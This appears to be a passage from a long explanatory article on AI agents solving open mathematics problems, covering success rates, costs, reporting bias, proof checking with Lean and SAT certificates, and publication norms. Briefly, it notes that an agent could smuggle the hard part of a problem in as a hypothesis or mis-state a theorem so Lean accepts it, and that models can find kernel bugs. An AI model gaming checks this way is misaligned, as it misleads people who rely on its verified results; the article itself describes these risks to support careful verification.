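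The gains were uneven. The totals for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed by at most two problems in either direction, and most of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempts stalled in repeated statements that no progress was possible. Some of the seven may also reflect training data. In a stricter count, Yao and colleagues excluded problems that OpenAI models had helped to solve and those whose solutions predated the model's training cutoff. GPT-6.1-sol solved four of the remaining 15.

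Telling an agent to continue requires no mathematics, so it may be the easiest improvement for a layperson to make. Deciding when to stop paying for further attempts is harder. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open. Five models had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

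Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved the first two conjectures in all six and all four attempts, always for less than $300. It also solved three new ones, two of them in only one of three attempts. But 172 attempts on 56 others produced nothing. A second or third run can therefore be worthwhile, but after several full runs have failed, the money is probably better spent on a different problem.

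### Success rates and costs

The success rates in these studies are low, even though the lists of solved problems are impressive.

| Study | Problems | Conditions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 open Erdős statements | Up to 3,000 rounds of work each | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 open OEIS conjectures | First terms of the sequence had to match | 44 (9%) |
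| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 difficult Erdős conjectures | $300 and 72 hours each | 2 by GPT-6 Astra (3%), none by four other models |
| Yao and colleagues | 40 problems settled in 2026 | Three hours each, no web access | 0 to 7, depending on the agent (up to 18%) |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The DeepMind team attempted every Erdős statement that volunteers and colleagues had already translated into Lean, including variants and parts of problems. Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, while everything in the last row was known to have a solution. None of the rates can simply be applied to a neglected question from an old Soviet list, which could well be easier than most of these problems. The count of nine is also generous. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and they consider four of those unambiguously resolved.

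A more elaborate agent isn't always better value. The simplest agent in the DeepMind study ran independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each wrote a proof in Lean, read the error messages and tried again. The most elaborate one could also call AlphaProof, and its copies shared a pool of drafts that other models ranked. The team used the elaborate agent for the original search, then ran the simple one on the nine solved statements, and it solved them all. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest statements but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

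The team tested the simple agent only on the nine problems the elaborate one had solved, so we can't tell from this comparison which problems only the simple agent would have solved. The choice of model clearly mattered, because the simple agent solved none of the nine when it ran on smaller models. For someone working alone, a strong model and an automatic checker are probably more useful than a complicated team of agents.

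The cost of a success depends heavily on whether one counts the failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, and they acknowledge that the reported costs leave out the considerable expense of finding out which problems were tractable. If each of the 353 attempts in the DeepMind study is assumed to have cost $300, the total would be $105,900, or about $11,800 for each of the nine successes. If only the four unambiguous solutions count, each would cost about $26,500.

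Adamczewski and Bloom arrive at a similar figure for their benchmark, roughly $10,000 per solution. Their additional attempts were less efficient, and altogether they spent more than $220,000 on computing to solve five conjectures, or over $44,000 each.

### Why reported successes are misleading

Suppose that 100 people each spend $300 on one problem, with the DeepMind study's success rate of 9 in 353. Each has about a 2.5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (344/353)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Anyone who succeeds can truthfully say that an agent solved an open problem for $300, although the group spent $30,000. If only the successes make the news, readers will greatly overestimate their own chances.

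Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The two papers on Kourovka problems each present eight solutions, but neither gives the number of problems that its agents failed to solve. According to Liu, OpenAI did disclose in October 2026 that the 722 manuscripts it released came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Even these figures don't give a success rate, because several manuscripts can belong to one family of results and about half were unverified at the time.

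Accounts of an agent's success can also leave out human help. Harmonic's team call Aristotle's solutions autonomous because it found the proof strategies without being told which mathematical steps to take. But they chose the problems, corrected some of the statements and found ways to keep it working. A user without their experience might get much worse results from the same agent.

The accountant may have succeeded on the first attempt at a single problem, or only after months of failures on dozens of others. Which of these happened affects how impressive the result is and how much it should encourage other amateurs. A log of every problem attempted, with the time and money spent on each, would show which it was. Keeping one would take little extra effort, since systems such as Rethlas already save their failed attempts to avoid repeating them.

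## Checking a proof one cannot referee oneself

A log of attempts shows how much work a result took, but not whether the result is correct. An accountant who can't referee a group-theory proof can still check it by, roughly from weakest to strongest, asking the same model again, asking a different model, repeating the computations with a separate program, checking a certificate, checking a proof in Lean, or having a specialist read it. The last two are hard to rank because Lean is better than any human reader at finding a broken step but can't detect that a proof answers the wrong question.

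### Asking the same model, or a different one

The easiest check is to open a new session and ask the model that wrote the proof to look for errors. This can catch slips, such as a forgotten case or a wrong sign. But the model may repeat its own misreadings, so ten approvals from it are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

A model from another company is less likely to make the same mistake. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) worked on a question about compressing sequences of symbols, using agents running on Anthropic's Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex to find the proofs and review each other's work. But Lean also checked the technical details, and Mayer read the main text in full and checked the main Lean definitions and statements, so we can't tell from the paper how well the cross-review would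 have worked alone. Liu describes a flawed number-theory proof that survived 12 rounds of review by models from both companies, which is a good reason not to rely on cross-review.

For a non-specialist, a reviewing model's objections are more useful than its approval, which gives them nothing to follow up. An objection usually points to a specific line, and the accountant can ask for that line in more detail, test it on a small example or show it to someone who knows the subject.

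### Repeating the computation

Some proofs depend on facts that a computer can recalculate. *The Small Davenport Constant of the Heisenberg Group of Order 343* (Volkmann, 2026) needed a list of collections of numbers from 1 to 6, with repeats allowed, that add up to a multiple of 7 and contain no smaller collection that does. For example, {1, 6} and {1, 1, 5} belong on the list, but {1, 2, 5, 6} doesn't, because 1 + 6 is already 7. There are 47 such collections, and a second program, written separately, gave the same count.

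Anyone could have an agent write a third program. The agent should see only the definition, not Volkmann's code or the number 47, so that it can't copy a mistake or fit its program to the expected answer. If the new program also finds three collections of size two, eight of size three, and so on up to six of size seven, a programming error is unlikely.

Programs that share a wrong definition can agree and all be wrong. Their agreement also doesn't show that the 47 collections prove what the paper uses them to prove. But when the answer to an open problem is a small counterexample, recomputing it may be almost all the checking needed.

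### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a finite object or log that a simple program can check to confirm a result, no matter how someone found the result. For example, the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime. Checking it takes one multiplication, which is easier than finding the two factors.

It is harder to certify that something doesn't exist, as Volkmann's paper illustrates. The Heisenberg group of order 343 consists of three-by-three matrices with 1s on the diagonal and 0s below it. The three entries above the diagonal are remainders on division by 7, so there are 7³ = 343 matrices. The two entries next to the diagonal are labelled a and b, and the corner entry c. The question is how many matrices one can collect, with repeats allowed, before some of them must multiply to the identity in some order.

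It is easy to collect 18 matrices with no selection whose product is the identity. One example is six copies each of three matrices, which have a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 respectively and 0 for their other two entries. Multiplying matrices adds their a entries and their b entries. Six copies aren't enough to make either total a multiple of 7, so a product equal to the identity can't use any matrix of the first two kinds. That leaves between one and six copies of the matrix with c = 1, and their product isn't the identity either.

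An earlier preprint had shown that the maximum lies between 18 and 24. Volkmann proved that it is exactly 18 by showing that every collection of 19 contains some matrices that multiply to the identity. There are about 2 × 10³¹ such collections, too many to check one by one. Volkmann ruled out some kinds by mathematical argument and others by exhaustive enumeration, and gave the remaining thirty cases to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions.

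The solver searched for a pattern that a collection of 19 could follow without containing such a product. Whenever it proposed one, other code looked for a reason the pattern failed and added a condition, called a cut, to exclude every pattern with the same defect. This continued until no pattern satisfied all the conditions. Across the cases, the search started with 9,920,815 cuts and added another 27,207.

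A bug in the solver could make it report that nothing was left when something was. It therefore also produced a proof log in a format called LRAT, in which each line is a new conclusion with a list of the earlier lines that imply it. A tiny log might start from four conditions:

1. A or B is true.
2. A is true or B is false.
3. A is false or B is true.
4. A is false or B is false.

The log then needs only two more lines:

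5. A is true (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 3, 4 and 5).

To check line 5, the checker assumes that A is false. Condition 1 then makes B true and condition 2 makes B false, a contradiction, so A must be true. For line 6, with A true, conditions 3 and 4 make B both true and false. The checker doesn't have to search, because each line lists the conditions it needs. It can therefore be much simpler than the solver, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the argument.

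The log proves only that the conditions contradict each other. It could be flawless even if one cut had wrongly excluded a real counterexample, so Volkmann used a separately written checker to verify every cut. The log also doesn't cover the cases Volkmann settled by enumeration, one group of which contained about 5.5 million patterns. For those cases, a reader has to trust the programs or write new ones.

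Volkmann also reports a separate "implementation-level audit" of the encoding, the proof archives and the 18-matrix example. This is a narrower claim than review by an outside mathematician, and the caution is appropriate. Such an audit can show that the software matches the written argument, but someone who knows group theory still has to check that the argument covers every case.

### How Lean works

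Lean makes it possible to check a whole proof in a similar way. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the part of Lean that checks every logical step. This short example contains a definition, a statement and a proof:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

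theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as even if some k satisfies n = k + k. The next two lines state that if m and n are even, so is m + n. Everything after "by" is the proof. It takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, and uses a + b to show that m + n is even. The word "omega" calls a program that works out the remaining arithmetic.

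Lean expands these instructions into a detailed proof and passes it to the kernel. A bug in "omega", or a bad idea from an AI agent, may produce an invalid proof, but the kernel should reject it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions, the imported results and the axioms, which Lean assumes without proof.

Acceptance doesn't show that the definitions are right. If the first line ended in n = k instead of n = k + k, every number would satisfy "IsEven" despite the name, and the same proof would still pass.

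Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, which is useful while work is in progress. Lean gives a warning about the gap, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that if the gap is in another result that the theorem relies on, the editor can still show the check marks that normally mean a proof is complete. The command "#print axioms sum_even" finds such gaps by listing every axiom that the theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses no axioms other than propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. If the list includes sorryAx, there is a gap somewhere, and if it includes Lean.trustCompiler, the proof relies on the result of compiled code that the kernel didn't check. Any other axiom is an assumption that someone added, and it could be the claim that was supposed to be proved.

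The command doesn't list assumptions in the theorem's own statement. For instance, some of Mayer's formal results take a theorem from an earlier paper as a hypothesis. This is legitimate, and Mayer discloses it. But an agent could assume the entire hard part of an open problem as a hypothesis and still get a clean list of axioms.

*Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as strictly as deliberate attempts to deceive. The strongest check it describes uses a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building Lean code can run harmful commands. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the proof has the same statement as the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes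 the kernel.

The kernel can have bugs too. The Lean Language Reference describes one from 2026 that could let a false proof through even with comparator. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, but that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one unless explicitly asked to. Running several independently written checkers makes accepting a false proof much less likely. For a short proof about groups, a wrong statement is far more likely than a kernel bug.

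Until recently, a non-specialist could hardly have produced a Lean proof of a research result. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. An accountant could follow them too, but would have more trouble confirming that the formal statement matched the intended result.

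### Whether the statement matches the question

Statement fidelity means the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but an agent also looking for a disproof would find one immediately.

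Problem 3.46 is just as easy to spoil. It asks for a group with more than one, but finitely many, maximal locally soluble normal subgroups. Leaving out almost any part of that phrase makes the question easy:

| Words left out | What happens |
|---|---|
| "more than one" | Any locally soluble group is an answer, because it is its own only maximal locally soluble normal subgroup. |
| "finitely many" | The group that Baumslag, Kovács and Neumann published in 1965 is an answer. |
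| "maximal" | The symmetry group of a triangle is an answer, because it has three soluble normal subgroups. |
| "normal" | The rotation group of an icosahedron is an answer, because it has 21 maximal soluble subgroups. |
| "locally" | The answer changes from yes to no, because the product of two soluble normal subgroups is always soluble. |

A translation can also be wrong when it seems to include every word of the original. Lean's library, Mathlib, has a function that counts the members of a set and gives 0 if the set is infinite. Suppose an agent uses it to count the maximal locally soluble normal subgroups. Every group has at least one, so the agent writes "more than one" as "the count is not 1". It might also assume that the number of subgroups must be finite, since the count is a whole number. The 1965 group has infinitely many such subgroups, so its count is 0 and it satisfies this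 version. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof of a result that group theorists have known for six decades.

Even experts often make these mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, some from the Kourovka Notebook. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements in it. At least 83% of these errors were made while translating an accurate source into Lean. In other cases, the source was wrong or left out a condition that its author took for granted. For example, attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the original question needed several extra conditions, including that a number k in it is greater than 3 and not a power of two.

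The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. This suggests that if an agent quickly proves an old conjecture in Lean, the first thing to do is reread the statement. The maintainers also ask contributors to include simple facts that each new definition should satisfy.

A reader can use familiar groups to check a whole statement as well as a definition. If the one-element group, the triangle group or the icosahedron group satisfies a formal version of Problem 3.46, that version is almost certainly wrong, since group theorists are unlikely to have left such an easy question open for decades. This test would catch three of the five omissions in the table. It would miss the counting mistake, because the 1965 group is not a textbook example, so the reader should also check the formal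 version against known results about the problem.

Sometimes a reader has to go through a lot of code to find out what a theorem means. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to Xena's post, nobody seems to have checked all of them carefully. Of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

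Left to Solve, the website for volunteers' agents, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It uses Lean to check submissions, yet some of its 2,616 reported solutions were valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. According to Tom's Guide, the site acknowledges this and has separate categories for such proofs, already known results and proofs awaiting review. Without a breakdown by category, the total doesn't show how many of the original questions now have answers.

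### What a specialist can add

A specialist can often see at a glance that a statement is too easy, that an old theorem already answers it, or that the person who posed it meant something else. For example, the proposer of Problem 21.149 explained that he had meant to exclude more symmetries than the printed wording did, which checking in Lean could not have revealed.

Specialists are less reliable at checking long, detailed arguments, where a wrong sign is easy to overlook. According to Xena's post, three of the OpenAI papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. Specialists' time is also scarce. It makes sense to let programs check the steps and to ask the specialist about the definitions, the statement and the earlier literature, which may take an hour instead of a month.

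### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which is too much for any human to read, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence that the proof was correct.

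They were confident in the proof without having to understand the argument. The formal statement was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts. Loeffler and Stoll had published their work on it more than a year earlier (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code.

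Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Claude had helped to find the proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, but the results came from the checking programs, which other people could run without Claude.

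The proof had therefore given mathematicians certainty that the hypothesis was true, but not yet an understanding of why. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as valuable for both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The newsletter Understanding AI predicted that mathematicians would spend months studying the proof for insights.

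An accountant's inability to explain a proof is therefore not a reason to reject it. But the Riemann proof had a famous, carefully vetted statement and dozens of volunteers eager to check it overnight. An obscure question from a Soviet list would probably have neither, so the accountant would have to supply more of the evidence.

### A checklist for claims like the accountant's

The public details of the accountant's result don't answer any of these questions:

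1. What is the exact wording of the problem, and which edition or paper does it come from?
2. Is there something that others can inspect, such as a counterexample, a certificate, a Lean file or a written proof?
3. If there is a Lean proof, who wrote the formal statement, and does any well-known example already satisfy it?
4. Does the Lean proof use only the three standard axioms, with no extra hypotheses in the theorem?
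5. Has someone else run the checks on their own computer, preferably with a separately written program?
6. Has a specialist, ideally the person who posed the problem, confirmed that the result answers the intended question and that nobody had answered it before?

A small counterexample can be convincing without Lean if other people have recomputed it. A long written proof that only AI models have reviewed should count as unverified, no matter how many of them approved it.

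## Getting an outsider's result published and accepted

An outsider with a checked proof still has to write it up clearly, credit earlier work, explain what the AI did and put the files somewhere permanent. Then the people who maintain the problem list need to hear about it, and specialists have to find it worth reading. The closest documented comparison with the accountant is Liam Price, the amateur who settled an Erdős problem with a single prompt. Other people did most of this work for him.

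### How Price's proof reached mathematicians

Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. His problem concerns "primitive" sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} isn't, because 2 divides 6. Erdős scored such a set by adding up 1/(n ln n) for every number n in it, where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is about 0.32 for {4, 6, 9} and about 1.64 for the set of all primes.

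Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the primes. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score for sets of large numbers falls towards 1 as the numbers grow. Lichtman tried to prove that too but got stuck.

Price knew none of this history when he pasted the problem into ChatGPT on an idle Monday afternoon. According to Scientific American, he thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Barreto realised that it was special and alerted experts. Late in 2025 the two had tried randomly chosen Erdős problems on the free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher had then given each of them a Pro subscription.

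Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard steps. The model instead started with a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Lichtman described the raw proof as "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what the proof meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version that brings out the main idea. They already see other uses for the idea, though Tao thinks it is too early to judge its long-term significance.

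Price's part was to try the problem, notice that the answer might be right, and show it to someone who could judge whether it was. An accountant could do the first two just as well, but the third may be harder with a problem from a Soviet list. Price posted his solution on a website that experts on Erdős problems already follow, whereas the person who posed a group-theory question in 1969 may have died or left the field.

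### From a correct proof to one that people understand

According to the technology site The Decoder, Tao argues that AI makes it possible to generate ideas with almost no effort, so verification becomes the bottleneck. But a verified proof can still lack an explanation of how someone might have found it, which journals expect and other mathematicians learn from. Because AI proofs often don't suit journals, Tao suggests building libraries of rough machine proofs for people to refine.

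Even a well-explained proof takes time to become part of the field. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published on 11 September, describes how this happens with famous problems. Mathematicians give talks about a new solution, discuss it and simplify it until, ideally, a textbook version exists that graduate students or even undergraduates can study.

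Four days later Tao's blog carried a guest post by Henry Cohn, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The title of Cohn (2026), *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, borrows a programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. Cohn argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but going through them carefully can be slow and unpleasant. The community also gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, so whoever publishes a raw proof can take the credit and leave the polishing to others.

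Cohn's example of an undigested proof is Shinichi Mochizuki's published, claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers. It didn't involve AI. Cohn hasn't studied the papers and assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even if it is, it has had little of the hoped-for impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

How much work an outsider's result leaves for other people depends on the answer. Anyone who knows what a free group is can check the counterexample to Problem 17.32 by hand in a few minutes. A hundred pages of machine-written lemmas would leave other people nearly all the work of understanding the proof, even if Lean accepted every line. Tao made this complaint about the AI companies on a podcast in November 2026, comparing their proofs to a pile of "toxic waste" that gets only minimal cleanup (Faisal,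 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*).

### What to publish with the proof

The most detailed advice on this is *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) and dated 29 September 2026. The group's nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board, and with its agreement they created an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

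The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. A "clear plurality", which may be less than a majority, supported the recommendations. The group addressed them to AI companies, and first asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use. But an accountant who can't follow an agent's proof is in much the same position as a company whose staff can't follow its model's proof.

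AGMAI treats a paper differently depending on whether a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it. If so, the mathematician should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the proof yet, the people releasing it should:

- search the literature thoroughly, and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if the model rediscovered them;
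- have a model rewrite the proof as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements;
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that provides a permanent identifier and records later changes;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised;
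- explain how they came to use AI on this problem and, if they release many results at once, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

An accountant could do most of this with an agent's help. AGMAI says the companies should also pay for the work of understanding their proofs, but few individuals could afford that. An outsider with a long proof would do better to find a specialist willing to become a co-author, so that the paper has an author who understands it.

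A short counterexample needs far less. For Problem 17.32, one page could give the wording and edition of the problem, the definitions of w and φ, the calculation showing that three elements generate the group, and the map to the triangle's symmetries showing that two don't. A second page could give the prompts and the results of the literature search. The proposer and the notebook's editors should see these pages before any journalist does, because they may know of an earlier solution or have meant a different question.

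Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, suggests that mathematicians who use agents should follow the standards of experimental science and explain in detail how they got the result. A commenter replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks a person to reproduce the moment when an idea came to them. Woit answered that reproducibility wasn't his point. He said mathematicians need to know what the new tools can do and how to use them, and may want to treat the result of a single "solve this" prompt differently from original human work. Woit has the better argument in the accountant's case, because the article's wider lesson depends on what the person did and what the agents did. The proof, if there is one, would settle only whether the result is correct.

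### Taking responsibility and sharing credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026, after a conference in Leiden and eight months of drafting, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration calls for each paper to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources its authors used. It allows only people, not AI systems, to receive credit, and it holds the human authors alone responsible for the correctness of the proof and for complete, accurate citations.

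That last duty is awkward for someone who doesn't know the field. Authors can rely on Lean for much of the checking for correctness, but it can't show whether the central idea came from a 1974 paper in the model's training data. Under the declaration, authors who can't trace their sources properly should say so in the paper. An accountant can honestly make that admission and will probably need to.

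Scientific American left the credit ambiguous in Price's case, describing the problem as one that he "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve". Academics worry about credit because jobs and grants depend on who proved what. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to judge mathematicians more by talks, discussion and mentoring. An accountant doesn't need a publication record to keep their job, so they could describe their own role as choosing the problem and running the agents, and let a specialist take the credit for a readable proof.

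The declaration also states that press releases and blog posts can support peer review but can't replace it. The same is true of an article in a trade magazine.

### Posting a preprint without an academic post

Most mathematicians share new papers on arXiv, a free online archive whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. The archive received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when the submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

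Rejected papers count towards the limit, because they take up moderators' time too, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider. A joint paper counts only towards the uploader's limit. Moderators have also complained about thin papers and about work that authors split into several parts.

Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now limits how much science enters the record each month, when the amount should depend on how much science people are doing. That is true, but without a cap volunteers would still run out of time, and careful papers would wait behind careless ones. The cap hardly affects an accountant with one result. Someone with twelve results would need six months to post them separately and would do better to collect them in one paper, as Ionin and Semidetnov did with their eight.

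Getting permission to post is a bigger obstacle. Only registered authors with trusted status can submit papers, and a newcomer gets that status when one trusted author vouches for them, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. An academic can ask a colleague, but an accountant may have to write to strangers, who receive many such requests and have good reason to be wary. A two-page counterexample with a program that checks it is much easier to vouch for than a long proof. The person who proposed the problem is a natural first person to ask.

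In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain errors in AI-generated text that they didn't check. The Insider lists invented references and leftover chatbot remarks as typical signs of such text. Looking up every reference takes no mathematical training, so even an outsider can be expected to do it.

There are other places to post a paper. RMF24 mentions Hexagon, a new site for "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that people still need to verify and understand. Zenodo, a general research repository, could hold a proof and its code, and it issued the permanent identifier for the Leiden Declaration. But specialists may be less likely to come across a paper there, so a direct message to the editors of the problem list matters even more.

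### Whether such solutions help mathematics

In their declaration, the medallists concede that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field. By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatories, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies there that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Price's proof offers some support to both sides, since a machine's answer did give experts a new idea, but only after two of them had worked to extract it.

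M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He argues that it is strange to blame machines for being good at it. His criticism of universities is fair, but it gives no reason to want more proofs that nobody understands.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares AI solutions to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest rather than climbing it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* responds that humanity is hardly worse off for the extra knowledge. Tao, however, thinks it could be. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that AI is using up the supply of fruitful open problems, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can lead others to direct huge amounts of computing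 power at them. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), answers that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, rather than keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

Tao's worry applies much more to a problem someone is working on now than to a question like 3.46, which no one seems to have worked on for decades. A solved problem can still teach people a lot. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier, and looked at the differences between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers repeatedly always leads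 to a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Euler's proof didn't spoil the discovery for him, although a chatbot that gave him the answer might have.

Opinions about outsiders are just as divided. The Leiden Declaration welcomes researchers from other disciplines and asks mathematicians to make their standards explicit and accessible, while asking newcomers to respect the field's values. Professional mathematicians often criticise outsiders' AI-generated papers for a lack of depth, RMF24 reports. Some will refuse to engage on principle. The Association for Human Mathematics reportedly has 752 members, who pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*.

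Cohn's description of problem lists suggests fairer terms. He writes that people publish open problems as an invitation to others, and that those who solve one are expected to help everyone understand the solution and to pose new problems when they can. That invitation doesn't require a mathematics degree. An accountant may struggle to think of a good next question, but could at least ask the agent where else the method works and pass its suggestions to someone who can judge which are worth pursuing.

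## Whether the same approach works in accounting and other fields

The headline of Sater's article is about one mathematics problem, and its summary line is about every field. The argument that connects them has four steps:

1. AI makes technical work cheap to produce.
2. Expert review of that work stays slow and scarce.
3. Some work costs much less to test than to review.
4. Every field should therefore build tests that it can run at scale.

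The summary line leaves out only the third step, which the mathematics problem presumably illustrates. The conclusion covers every field even though that step applies only to some work, so the argument depends on how much of a field's work can be tested with little effort.

The first two steps are easy to support. Entrepreneur's *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?* describes a financial services company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting AI tools, and soon had a million lines waiting for review. AI use is also common among accountants. IT-Online's *What AI changes about being an accountant* (2026) cites a May survey by the software company Intuit in which 88% of 725 US accounting professionals had used AI for at least one client service in the past year.

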